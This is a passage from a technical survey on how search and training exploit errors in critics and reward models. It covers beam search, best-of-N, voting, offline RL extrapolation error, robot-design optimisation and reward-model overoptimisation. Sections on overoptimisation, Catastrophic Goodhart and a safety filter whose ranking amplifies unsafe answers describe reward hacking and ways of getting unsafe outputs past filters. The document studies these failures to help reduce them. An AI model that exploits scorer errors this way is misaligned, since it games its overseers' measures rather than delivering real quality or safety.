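With process rewards, all three models improved by 3.4 to 8.9 points. With perplexity, Qwen gained nothing, Llama lost 5.4 points, and Mistral lost 3.9. These losses are uncertain because they are only about 1.5 and 1.2 times their standard errors, if the figures for widths 1 and 4 are treated as independent. Comparing the results question by question would be more precise.

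Beam search with width 4 also requires 16 candidates per step, but the table compares it only with a single sample. The table doesn't show whether beam search uses that computation better than reranking or voting on complete answers would.

### Testing the limit on useful candidates

Dalal and colleagues explain these results with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates. They assume that exactly one of n candidates is correct, that its true quality exceeds that of the others by a gap Δ, and that every score has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The highest score among the n − 1 incorrect candidates is then inflated by roughly σ√(2 log(n − 1)), while the score of the correct candidate is right on average. Setting the inflation equal to the gap gives the limit

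$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

When the gap is 2.33 times the noise, the limit is 16 candidates, which corresponds to a beam of width 4. When the gap is close to zero, the limit is 2 candidates, so no search is worthwhile.

The weak point is the assumption that exactly one candidate is correct, however many the generator writes. Every additional candidate is then wrong, so even a random pick is less likely to be correct as n grows. The table compares this with a pool in which each candidate independently has a 50 per cent chance of being correct. The gap equals the noise, so the formula gives a limit of 2.6 candidates.

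| Probability of a correct choice | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one correct, random pick | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Exactly one correct, critic's pick | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Half correct on average, random pick | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half correct on average, critic's pick | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The critic is equally good in both cases. With independent sampling, its choices keep improving far beyond the supposed limit, as they must when its errors are normally distributed with the same spread for every candidate. Even with exactly one correct candidate, the critic does not stop being useful at the limit. With a gap of 2.33 and 16 candidates, it finds the correct one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for a random pick.

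Dalal and colleagues call their assumption the hardest case for beam search and describe the limit as a lower bound on the safe width, so a search wider than the limit will not necessarily do harm. The experiments do not test the formula, because nobody measured Δ or σ. Dalal and colleagues instead inferred a low limit for perplexity from the flat or falling curves and a limit of at least 16 candidates for process rewards from the rising ones.

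Errors with the same distribution for every candidate cannot explain a loss from search. If the unaided generator finishes the work, the continuations of a partial solution have, on average, the same value as the partial solution itself. If the errors are unrelated to value, the highest-scoring continuations are on average at least as good as the others, so keeping them cannot lower the beam's average value at any step, even when the errors are heavy-tailed. If the losses of Llama and Mistral were more than chance, perplexity must have ranked worse steps higher, which is plausible because a repeated phrase or a confident guess can be very predictable.

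Dalal and colleagues also examined individual searches by Mistral on biology questions. In 25 cases, Mistral answered correctly without search but incorrectly with search at width 4, and the path found by search consistently scored higher than the answer without search. They call this reward inversion. But a search that selects for high scores will usually find a path that scores higher than a single unselected sample, whether or not its answer is right.

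The two best scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44 per cent of 2,770 selections. Dalal and colleagues compare these selections to a coin flip. Choosing at random between candidates does not lower accuracy on average, so small margins can explain why selecting by perplexity didn't improve accuracy, but not why it reduced it.

One proposed correction is to subtract the estimated inflation from the highest score, though its proposers have not tested it. This would make the reported score more accurate, but it gives no reason to prefer the runner-up.

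### A language model's probabilities as an implicit critic

Losses are larger when beam search looks for the most probable text. *Supervised Optimism Correction* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token each time. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B in per cent, with a beam width of 5.

| Version of the model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, beam | MATH-500, greedy | MATH-500, beam |
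|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 85.3 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 8.8 |
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | 87.3 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 41.4 |
| Fine-tuned with the extra loss | 86.7 | 87.9 | 53.4 | 60.4 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into token probabilities, as an implicit Q. The corresponding state value is V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summed over all tokens. If the Q of each token equals the V of the state it leads to, the log-probabilities along a path add up to

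$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t) = Q(s_T,a_T) - V(s_0)$$

All candidates share the starting state s₀, so beam search keeps the paths whose latest token has the highest Q. Zhang and colleagues argue that Q is often too high in states that training barely covered, and that beam search selects for these overestimates. Greedy decoding is less affected because an error in Q matters only if it changes which next token ranks first.

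Their remedy adds a training-loss term that raises V in the states of the worked solutions. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it made beam search much more accurate but greedy decoding slightly less accurate.

The gains are large, but the explanation for them is less certain. Adding a constant to all logits in a state changes V without changing any probability. Ordinary fine-tuning depends only on the probabilities, so it does not force the logits to satisfy the equation above. A model could also reduce the extra loss by adding such a constant. In practice, training raises the logits of already likely tokens most, so the benefit may come from greater confidence in familiar solutions rather than from correcting overestimated values. Beam search as Zhang and colleagues describe it also favours short answers, because each extra token lowers the total log-probability.

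Beam search can also improve scores. On GSM8K, the base version of a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, scored 56.1 per cent with beam search and 48.7 per cent with greedy decoding.

### The ceiling set by false positives

A critic trained to judge steps can also accept too many wrong ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* reports that the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95 per cent of correct steps but also 69 per cent of incorrect ones. The training data may partly explain this. In PRM800K, 73 per cent of the labelled steps are correct but only 14 per cent of the complete solutions are, because a long solution can contain many correct steps and one mistake that makes it wrong.

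Such false positives limit what best-of-N can achieve, as in the earlier example of an accept-or-reject scorer whose accuracy levelled off at 0.77. More generally, suppose a share p of answers is correct, and such a scorer accepts a share α of incorrect answers and rejects a share β of correct ones. In a large pool, accuracy approaches

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha}$$

This is the scorer's precision. In *OC-PRM*, an earlier version of the same work, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues identify it as the ceiling on accuracy. Both versions conclude that false positives cap accuracy, while false negatives mainly increase the number of samples needed.

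The conclusion about false negatives is exact only if the scorer never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose 30% of answers are correct (p = 0.3) and the scorer accepts 10% of the wrong ones (α = 0.1). The ceiling is then 0.81 if the scorer accepts every correct answer, but 0.68 if it rejects half of them, because wrong answers make up a larger share of those it accepts.

Agrawal and colleagues reduce false positives by training on pairs of a correct and an incorrect step that follow the same partial solution. The 2026 version also uses later steps from the same solution as incorrect examples, because a valid step can still come too early. This lowered the share of incorrect steps accepted from 69 to 47 per cent but raised the share of correct steps rejected from 4 to 13 per cent. If the same rates applied to whole answers and 30 per cent of answers were correct, the ceiling would rise from 0.37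 to 0.44.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* also reports accuracy gains of up to 22 per cent in beam search and up to 33 per cent in best-of-N. Both methods made the final choice by a vote weighted by the scores, so the gains don't show how well the new scorer would pick a single winner.

### Ranking answers that have passed a safety filter

The precision ceiling assumes that all accepted answers are tied. Many systems instead filter out unsafe answers with one model and rank the remaining ones with another. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that this ranking can make a small fault in the filter much worse or partly offset it.

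They sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 test prompts from collections designed to elicit harmful behaviour. Llama Guard, a learned safety filter, rejected some answers, and a reward model picked the highest-scoring answer from the rest. A separate classifier then judged whether that answer was unsafe. The rates below rely on this classifier's judgements, which can also be wrong.

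With the reward model Beaver, the share of unsafe picks rose from 9.1 per cent with one candidate per prompt (N = 1) to 13.4 per cent with 256. With Skywork, another reward model, it fell from 9.1 to 6.8 per cent over the same range. The candidates, filter and safety labels were identical, so only the ranking can explain the difference. At N = 256, prompts with no safe answer left after filtering accounted for just 1.6 percentage points of the unsafe share under either model. The other unsafe picks had scored higher than at least one safe alternative.

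Wachi and colleagues prove that, in large pools, the safety of the chosen answer depends on whether safe or unsafe answers more often reach extremely high reward scores. In the worst case, every unsafe answer that passes the filter outscores every safe one. If such answers make up 1 per cent of all samples, the system picks one 95 per cent of the time when choosing from about 300. This can happen even when the filter's average error is tiny.

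Wachi and colleagues also tested a milder rule, which samples among the accepted answers and gives higher-scoring ones more weight. It limits how far ranking can amplify the filter's mistakes, whatever the pool size, but it cannot remove unsafe answers that have passed the filter. With Skywork, whose ranking happened to favour safe answers, the milder rule picked unsafe answers 8.7 per cent of the time, more often than taking the highest-scoring answer did. The proofs cover independently sampled complete answers. Wachi and colleagues suspect that search over partial answers could amplify the errors more strongly, but they did not test this.

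### Value-guided search over long reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and it can be hard to tell where one step ends. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by searching over blocks of 4,096 tokens.

One value critic, with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on 2.5 million solutions. To create the data, existing solutions were cut at random points and a small reasoning model continued them. Each token of the new text was labeled according to whether the solution ended up correct, incorrect or unfinished. The critic's score estimates the probability that the small model will reach a correct ending from a given point, which is that model's value function V.

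In the search, the generator writes two candidate next blocks for each partial solution, and the system keeps the half of all candidates that the critic scores highest. Each completed solution then counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted by its score. With the same small model generating and a budget of 256 solutions, this method correctly answered 45.7 per cent of the problems from four mathematics competitions. A weighted vote without search reached 43.2 per cent, and an unweighted vote reached 39.7 per cent. The four competitions have 120 problems, so the gain from search alone is about three problems. Choosing blocks at random while keeping the final vote did worse than choosing them with the critic.

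The search brought no such benefit when Wang and colleagues replaced the final vote with best-of-N. The critic could evidently improve the pool of answers as a whole but could not reliably pick the best one.

The selection was also quite mild. The average solution had about 11,200 tokens, so a typical search made only about three rounds of choices, each discarding half of the candidates. Smaller blocks lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, one of the competitions. They add rounds in which a good path can be deleted, and the candidates probably differ less in value. The critic in *VinePPO* faced this harder task when choosing among single steps, and it mostly did no better than chance.

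The critic may have helped partly by avoiding solutions that would reach the length limit before they were finished. The small model often reached this limit, and the critic had learned to score unfinished solutions as failures. Solutions from the search were about 12 per cent shorter on average.

A critic also has to suit the generator's style of reasoning. Math-Shepherd, which had helped the beam search on MR-BEN, reached only 41.6 per cent here with search and a weighted vote. When Wang and colleagues used their own critic to guide a generator with 7 billion parameters, it scored 5.9 points higher than with an unweighted vote. The advantage shrank to 1.4 points for a generator with 14 billion parameters, and on AIME 2025 that generator scored 59.6 per cent with the critic and 67.0 with the unweighted vote. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's reasoning differs too much from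 the critic's training data.

### Critic selection and majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no critic. The generator writes N solutions, and the system returns the most common final answer. When N is very large, majority voting succeeds only if the correct answer is more common than every wrong one. Best-of-N instead returns the solution that a critic scores highest. It can in principle pick a correct answer that is rare, but it can also pick a wrong answer because the critic overrated a single solution.

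A weighted vote lies between the two. If p_a is the share of solutions that reach answer a and w̄_a is their average score, a large pool selects the answer with the highest

$$p_a\,\bar w_a$$

Suppose 30 per cent of solutions reach the correct answer and 40 per cent reach the same wrong one. Majority voting over a large pool then picks the wrong answer. If votes are weighted by the critic's scores, the correct answer still beats that wrong one when its solutions score more than a third higher on average. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a single overrated solution adds at most one vote, so a larger pool dilutes rare scoring errors instead of giving them more chances to decide the result.

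*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* combined scoring with voting by letting only the top-scoring solutions vote. With 100 solutions per problem, accuracy was highest when the top three to five voted.

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, in *Weak Discriminative Verification Enables Strong Test-time Scaling*, compared critic selection, voting and a combination on the same generator. Their critic learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The combined rule groups solutions by final answer and chooses the group with the highest

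$$\bar r_a - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n_a+1}}$$

where r̄_a is the group's average score, n_a is the number of solutions in it, and α is 1. With 32 solutions, the penalty is 1.32 for an answer that appears once and 0.47 for one that appears 15 times. The rare answer therefore needs an average score at least 0.85 higher to win.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for a generator with 32 billion parameters and N = 32.

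| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 52.0 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Critic's highest score | 79.3 | 62.7 | 67.4 | 65.1 |
| Combined rule | 86.5 | 70.2 | 68.0 | 66.2 |

The critic alone did worse than voting on both AIME competitions, slightly better on LiveBench Math and better on the science questions of GPQA. The combination came first on all four. Each AIME competition has only 30 problems, so the combination's advantage over voting there is about one problem per competition. The narrow error margins that Montgomery and colleagues report come from redrawing solutions to the same problems, so they don't show how the methods would compare on new problems. They also chose α by experiment, which may make the combination look better than it is.

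The critic's cost was small. For an average AIME 2025 problem, generating 32 solutions took 1,103 seconds and scoring them took 16.

Voting works only if software can recognise when two answers are the same, as with a number or a multiple-choice option. Independently written proofs, programs and proposed next steps rarely match word for word, so a search over partial solutions still depends on the critic's ranking.

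## Training a generator against a critic

Best-of-N and beam search leave the generator unchanged. A developer can also train the generator on the critic's scores, or use the critic's gradient to alter an output directly. Both methods can exploit errors in the critic that selection would almost never encounter.

### Why training presses harder than selection

Best-of-N selection can only return outputs that the generator samples, and it makes any output at most N times as likely. A faulty output that the generator produces once in a billion samples therefore remains very rare for any practical N.

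Training has no such limit. Suppose it maximises the average score U minus β times the KL divergence from the original generator π₀. The ideal solution gives each output y the probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{U(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the critic scores the faulty output 10 and all others about 0. Best-of-64 returns the faulty output at most 64 times in a billion. Ideal training with β = 1 makes it about 22,000 times as likely as before training, which raises its probability to 0.002 per cent. With β = 0.4, the trained generator produces it 99 per cent of the time.

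Real training is less thorough. When a generator is trained on its own sampled outputs, the first updates can reinforce only what the original generator produces. But each update changes what the generator samples next, so it can gradually start to produce outputs that the critic misjudges.

Many robot controllers are trained by differentiating the critic and moving the policy's action in the direction that raises Q(s,a) fastest, so the policy can find high-scoring actions without sampling them by chance. No data determine that direction for state-action pairs outside the range of the critic's training data. If the critic's estimate happens to rise there, training moves the policy away from the data.

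### How one overrated action spreads in offline reinforcement learning

This problem is worst in offline learning. Fujimoto and colleagues gave the first account of it in 2019 and called it extrapolation error. A standard method alternates between two updates. The critic learns from the target

$$r + \gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

and the policy π changes so as to raise Q(s,π(s)). Suppose all recorded actions in a state s′ are worth 0.5. The critic gives 0.9 to an action that nobody recorded, which is really worth 0.1.

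1. The policy moves towards the unseen action because it has the highest score.
2. The targets for recorded steps that lead to s′ now contain 0.9 instead of 0.5, so the critic learns inflated values for actions well inside its support.
3. Bootstrapping carries the error further back. With γ = 0.99, the estimate ten steps before s′ is still too high by about 0.36.
4. Nobody tries the unseen action, so no return of 0.1 ever arrives to correct the estimate.

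The error can also grow, because a neural network shares its parameters across actions and raising the estimates for recorded actions often raises the estimate for the unseen one too. If the unseen action always scores b above the recorded ones in a task that never ends, the bias follows the earlier formula for repeated maximisation, γb/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an excess of 0.1 becomes a bias of 9.9. More data usually reduce b in ordinary maximisation bias, but more recordings of the same behaviour may not reduce it here, because they still don't contain the unseen action.

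Implicit Q-learning breaks the loop by keeping unseen actions out of the targets, while conservative critics lower their scores.

### Critic bias on real robots

A robot that keeps learning by trial can correct some of these errors, but not necessarily all. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured the remaining bias on a robot arm. A person watched the arm learn and took over when it went wrong. The existing method, HIL-SERL, trains on these episodes as they are. When the person rescues an attempt, the reward for success also raises the values of the bad movements that made the rescue necessary.

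The team's own method, PACT, tries to find those movements. A separate model, trained on 20 demonstrations per task, estimates how much of the task is complete. PACT looks for a drop in this estimate before the takeover, then compares the critic's scores for the robot's action and the person's action at the moment of takeover:

$$A = \max\big(Q(s,a_{\text{robot}}) - Q(s,a_{\text{human}}),\,0\big)$$

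PACT subtracts a share of A from the training targets in the faulty stretch. The share rises from 5 per cent at the start of the stretch to 100 per cent at the end. If the critic already ranks the person's action higher, A is zero and the targets don't change.

The table shows the critic's average score minus the observed return on the faulty stretches of successful episodes.

| Task | HIL-SERL | PACT |
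|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster handle | +0.029 | −0.042 |
| Insert a block | +0.114 | −0.061 |
| Pick up a banana | +0.019 | −0.107 |
| Move an eggplant to a plate | +0.054 | −0.146 |
| Move a part between pegs | +0.060 | −0.152 |

HIL-SERL overestimated the return on all five tasks, even though it used the lower of two critics' estimates in its targets. PACT underestimated the return on all five, and on four of them its average estimate was further from the observed return than HIL-SERL's.

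However, the observed return is higher than the robot would have achieved alone from the same positions, because it comes only from successful episodes that a person rescued. HIL-SERL's overestimation is therefore probably larger than the table shows, and PACT's underestimation is probably smaller.

The success rates are better evidence that the correction helped. PACT raised average success from 58.0 to 82.5 per cent. On the block-insertion task, it reached 90 per cent after 30 minutes, compared with 60 per cent without the critic correction. PACT also trains the policy directly to imitate the person's corrections, and removing this imitation training lowered success to 80 per cent. Liu and colleagues did not test how well either critic ranks a pool of actions.

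### Optimising robot designs through a frozen critic

In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) isolate what happens when an optimiser follows a critic's gradient. They trained a policy and a critic on simulated walking robots with randomly varied bodies, then froze both and used the critic's gradient to change the robot's design, including masses, joint positions, motor limits and control settings. The search covered 358 parameters for a four-legged robot, 514 for a humanoid and 688 for a six-legged robot.

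Their trust region is a penalty for moving away from a reference design, which here was the robot's normal design. The search maximises

$$\bar V(f) - \lambda\,\frac{\lVert f-f_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{D}$$

where f is the list of design parameters, D is their number, and V̄ is the average prediction of three output networks, or heads. The table compares searches with and without the penalty, averaged over three random starting designs. Predicted value and measured return are on different scales, so only their directions are comparable.

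| Robot and penalty | Predicted value, start to end | Return at start | Return after 20 steps | Return after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, λ = 0 | 2.4 to 6.2 | 27.6 | 14.1 | 8.7 |
| Four-legged, λ = 100 | 2.4 to 5.8 | 27.6 | 41.6 | 41.8 |
| Humanoid, λ = 0 | 2.3 to 5.6 | 0.2 | 14.3 | 2.4 |
| Humanoid, λ = 100 | 2.3 to 5.4 | 0.2 | 29.6 | 31.4 |
| Six-legged, λ = 0 | 0.6 to 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
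| Six-legged, λ = 100 | 0.6 to 5.2 | 2.3 | 17.7 | 20.0 |

Without the penalty, the four-legged robot's predicted value more than doubled while its return fell by two thirds. Predicted values rose about as much in the searches that worked, so the failure could not be detected from the predictions.

When Bohlinger and Peters moved random designs further from the reference design, predicted values and returns fell together. For the four-legged robot, the prediction dropped from 5.60 to 2.35 and the return from 40.1 to 19.0. The critic therefore did not overestimate unusual designs in general, and distance from the reference does not explain this failure by itself. Gradient ascent found the particular combinations of parameters that the critic overestimated.

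Bohlinger and Peters also exaggerated the design changes found by the penalised search. Predicted values roughly tracked returns until the changes were two to five times as large, depending on the robot. At five times, the humanoid's return had dropped from 30.7 to 4.4, but its predicted value had dropped only from 5.41 to 5.03.

The disagreement between the three heads rose before or during these collapses, which suggests it could serve as a warning. But when Bohlinger and Peters tried to limit the search by disagreement instead of distance, the limit was unreliable. The heads share part of their network and were trained on the same data, and their predictions were sometimes similar even for disastrous designs.

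With the trust region, most of the improvement came from moving towards the reference design, which engineers had already made work well, rather than from the critic. Over ten starting designs, the search with λ = 100 raised the return by 20.6 for the four-legged robot, 28.8 for the humanoid and 16.9 for the six-legged robot. A search that ignored the critic and only moved towards the reference design raised it by 19.6, 28.0 and 16.4.

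The critic was more useful when the reference design was poor. One test used a random design as both starting point and reference, with a weaker penalty of λ = 20. The return rose from 27.6 to 37.2 for the four-legged robot, from 0.2 to 18.5 for the humanoid and from 2.3 to 7.0 for the six-legged one. The test used only three designs per robot, and the results varied widely. With λ = 100, the six-legged robot's return fell almost to zero, so the penalty needs to suit the quality of the reference.

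### Fitted curves for language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a language model's true reward changes as optimisation increases its KL divergence from the original generator. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and used the large model's score as the true reward.

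With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and true reward measured relative to the original generator, two curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods, best-of-N and reinforcement learning (RL). For best-of-N, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at

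$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

where the true reward peaks at α²/(4β). The whole gain disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1).

The next table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-N, and α = 0.55 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning. The candidate counts come from the KL formula for best-of-N.

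| KL | Candidates needed | True reward, best-of-N | True reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.09 |
| 33 | – | – | 1.15 |
| 100 | – | – | 0.89 |

At a KL of 16, best-of-N has lost its entire gain, while reinforcement learning is still improving. Gao and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning generally needed more KL than best-of-N, both to improve the true reward and to reduce it.

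Two methods can reach the same KL and do different amounts of damage, because KL counts every change in the output distribution, whether or not it affects quality. Suppose a generator opens half its answers with one greeting and half with another. If training makes it always use the first, the KL rises by 0.69 without any change in value. If training instead makes a harmful answer go from one in a million samples to one in a hundred, the KL rises by only 0.08. Best-of-N changes the distribution only by favouring higher scores, whereas reinforcement learning also makes changes that do not raise the score. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the small reward model instead of equal KL, the results were much more alike.

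The best-of-N curve fitted to pools of up to 1,000 candidates also predicted results for pools of up to 60,000. Larger reward models caused less overoptimisation. More training comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

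The KL penalty brought no measurable benefit over stopping training early. At any given KL, the true reward was the same with and without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### What later work changed

Later studies support the finding that quality rises and then falls during training more firmly than they support the exact formulas. *Direct alignment* methods train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods well when GPT-4 judged quality. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N curve, fitted about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer the logarithm.

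For best-of-N, the formula predicts an eventual decline whenever β is positive, but Gui and colleagues' proof for log-concave errors shows that this is not inevitable. The formula also predicts unlimited losses at large d, which are impossible when the true value is a success probability. It describes the range that Gao and colleagues measured but is not a general law.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of training comparisons but did not identify an explicit law for its effect.

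Another prediction concerned retraining the reward model as the generator changes. If k fresh reward models each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total true reward is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k$$

The second round adds 0.69βd, and the third and fourth together add the same amount. This agrees with experiments by Wolf and colleagues, summarised in a 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues. In those experiments, retraining slowed overoptimisation, but each round brought less improvement than the one before.

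The same survey reports that, on validation tasks with fixed data, some recent reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring beat models that give a score directly. This advantage shrank, and often reversed, when developers trained generators against the reward models.

### When a KL penalty does not protect true value

The example of a harmful answer that costs only 0.08 in KL suggests a more serious problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a generator can earn an extremely high score at almost no KL cost without becoming any more useful. Their argument has four premises:

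1. The score is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error.
2. Under the original generator, the error makes the score heavy-tailed, so the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The true value V has a light tail.
3. A small shift of probability towards extreme scores is enough to raise the average. If outputs that score above t receive a total probability of 1/t, they contribute at least 1 to the average score.
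4. With a heavy tail, the KL cost of this shift approaches zero as t grows, because the extreme outputs were not rare enough to make it expensive.

The table gives the KL divergence for three score distributions: one with a heavy tail that falls as t⁻³, one with an exponential tail that falls as e⁻ᵗ, and a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold t | Heavy tail | Exponential tail | Normal tail |
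|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 500 |

Replacing 1/t with c/t raises the average score by at least about c. With a heavy tail, the KL divergence still approaches zero, so the average score can be made as high as one likes. Because V has a light tail, such a small KL divergence barely changes its average. Kwa and colleagues show that a language model can in principle implement this shift, since adding a token has a deterministic result and the score depends only on the finished text.

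The proof shows that such generators exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely raise both the score and the KL, which could also raise true value. They are more worried about systems that hold the KL at a fixed target. Once the score is very high, such a system may gain more by using its KL to produce more extreme errors than by using it to produce better answers.

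The proof also describes a failure to improve, not a fall below the original generator. If true values lie between 0 and 1, a standard inequality limits the change in their average to

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

A KL of 0.02 therefore limits the loss to at most 0.1. At a KL of 2 or more, the inequality does not limit the loss, and reinforcement learning often reaches a KL well above 2.

A critic that predicts a success probability can only give scores between 0 and 1, so it does not meet the heavy-tail premise. It can still overrate bad outputs, but it cannot score a tiny share of them high enough to dominate the average. The argument matters most for reward models whose scores have no upper limit.

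Kwa and colleagues tested two of these. The scores of a model based on Pythia 1.4B looked approximately normal on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, as did those of Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The team also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one for 1 per cent of outputs would have added 13.35 to the KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. The proof requires a far larger gain relative to the KL divergence.

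These tests suggest that heavy tails were not a practical problem for those two models, but they cannot rule out rarer extremes. Also, because the true values were unknown, the tests measured the distribution of scores rather than of errors.

Light tails do not guarantee success either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value can grow without limit as the penalty weakens if true value has no upper limit, true value and error both have light tails, and the two are independent. They consider independence unrealistic. In one of their examples without it, true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero for outputs worth more than 1 or less than −1, and normal with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. The error averages zero at every true value, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from outputs worth between −1 and 1 that have large errors. As selection for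 high scores gets stronger, the average true value of the selected outputs therefore cannot stay above 1.

Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, even though the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested had light tails. They also allow for other explanations, including heavier tails in the models Gao and colleagues used.

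## Training a critic that is harder to exploit

A KL penalty or a small candidate pool limits how far a system can exploit the critic's errors but doesn't remove them. Researchers have also tried to reduce the errors. Most wanted to keep inflated scores out of the training targets and judged success by the return of the trained policy. Few tested whether selecting from a fixed pool of candidates with the new critic gives better results.

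### The lower of two critics

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, introduced TD3, an algorithm for robot control that trains two critics and puts the lower estimate into the training target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\,Q_2(s',a')\big), \qquad a' = \pi(s')$$

They first tried double Q-learning with an older copy of the critic as the second critic, but the policy changes so slowly that the two were too similar for this to help much. Two separately trained critics did better but still overestimated. Both critics learned from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates, so the second sometimes gave the first one's highest-rated action an even higher value. Using the minimum of the two critics' estimates ensures that the target never exceeds what the first critic alone would have given.

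Taking the lower of the two critics' estimates counters overestimation but introduces some underestimation. If both critics are right on average and their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the lower estimate is on average 0.56σ too low. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this because a policy avoids underrated actions, so those errors spread less during training. In best-of-N selection, however, underrating a good candidate can cause it to be rejected.

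The lower of two critics' scores equals their mean minus half the gap between them. Ranking by the lower score can therefore select a different candidate than ranking by the mean only if the critics disagree more about some candidates than others.

Taking the lower of two critics' estimates requires training one more critic. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots by comparing average estimates over 10,000 states with the returns of 1,000 episodes, and found that it removed most of a clear overestimation. The correction can be too weak, however, since HIL-SERL used it and still overestimated returns on all five robot tasks described earlier.

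### Penalising disagreement in larger ensembles

Larger ensembles usually score a candidate by the mean of their estimates minus k times the standard deviation. MolmoAct2 used k = 0.5. With two critics and k = 1, the score equals the lower of the two estimates. The penalty is meant for candidates unlike the critics' training data, where networks initialized differently often extrapolate differently. In this example, three critics score one familiar candidate, A, and two unfamiliar ones, B and C.

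| Candidate | True value | Three critics' scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.62, 0.58, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.95, 0.45, 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.90, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Ranking by the mean alone selects B, with a regret of 0.70. Subtracting one standard deviation selects A and reduces the regret to 0.20, but subtracting only half a standard deviation still selects B. No value of k selects C, the best candidate.

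Now suppose all three critics overrate B in the same way and score it 0.77, 0.73 and 0.75. B's mean is still 0.75, but its standard deviation now equals A's, so B beats A at every value of k.

More critics don't solve this problem. Suppose each critic's error is the sum of a part that all critics share, with variance σ_c², and an independent part with variance σ_i². For M critics, the variance of the error in their mean is

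$$\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{M}$$

Adding critics shrinks only the second term, and disagreement among them reflects only σ_i. Critics trained on the same data and targets can easily share errors. On MolmoAct2, even ten critics did not prevent the collapse.

Park and Lee (2025), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning*, found an error shared by several world models, which are networks that predict the next state and reward. They trained the models on recordings of a four-legged robot in a maze. Where a thin wall separated two nearby positions, every model wrongly predicted that the robot could walk through it, so the robot planned short but impossible routes.

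### Lowering scores outside the data

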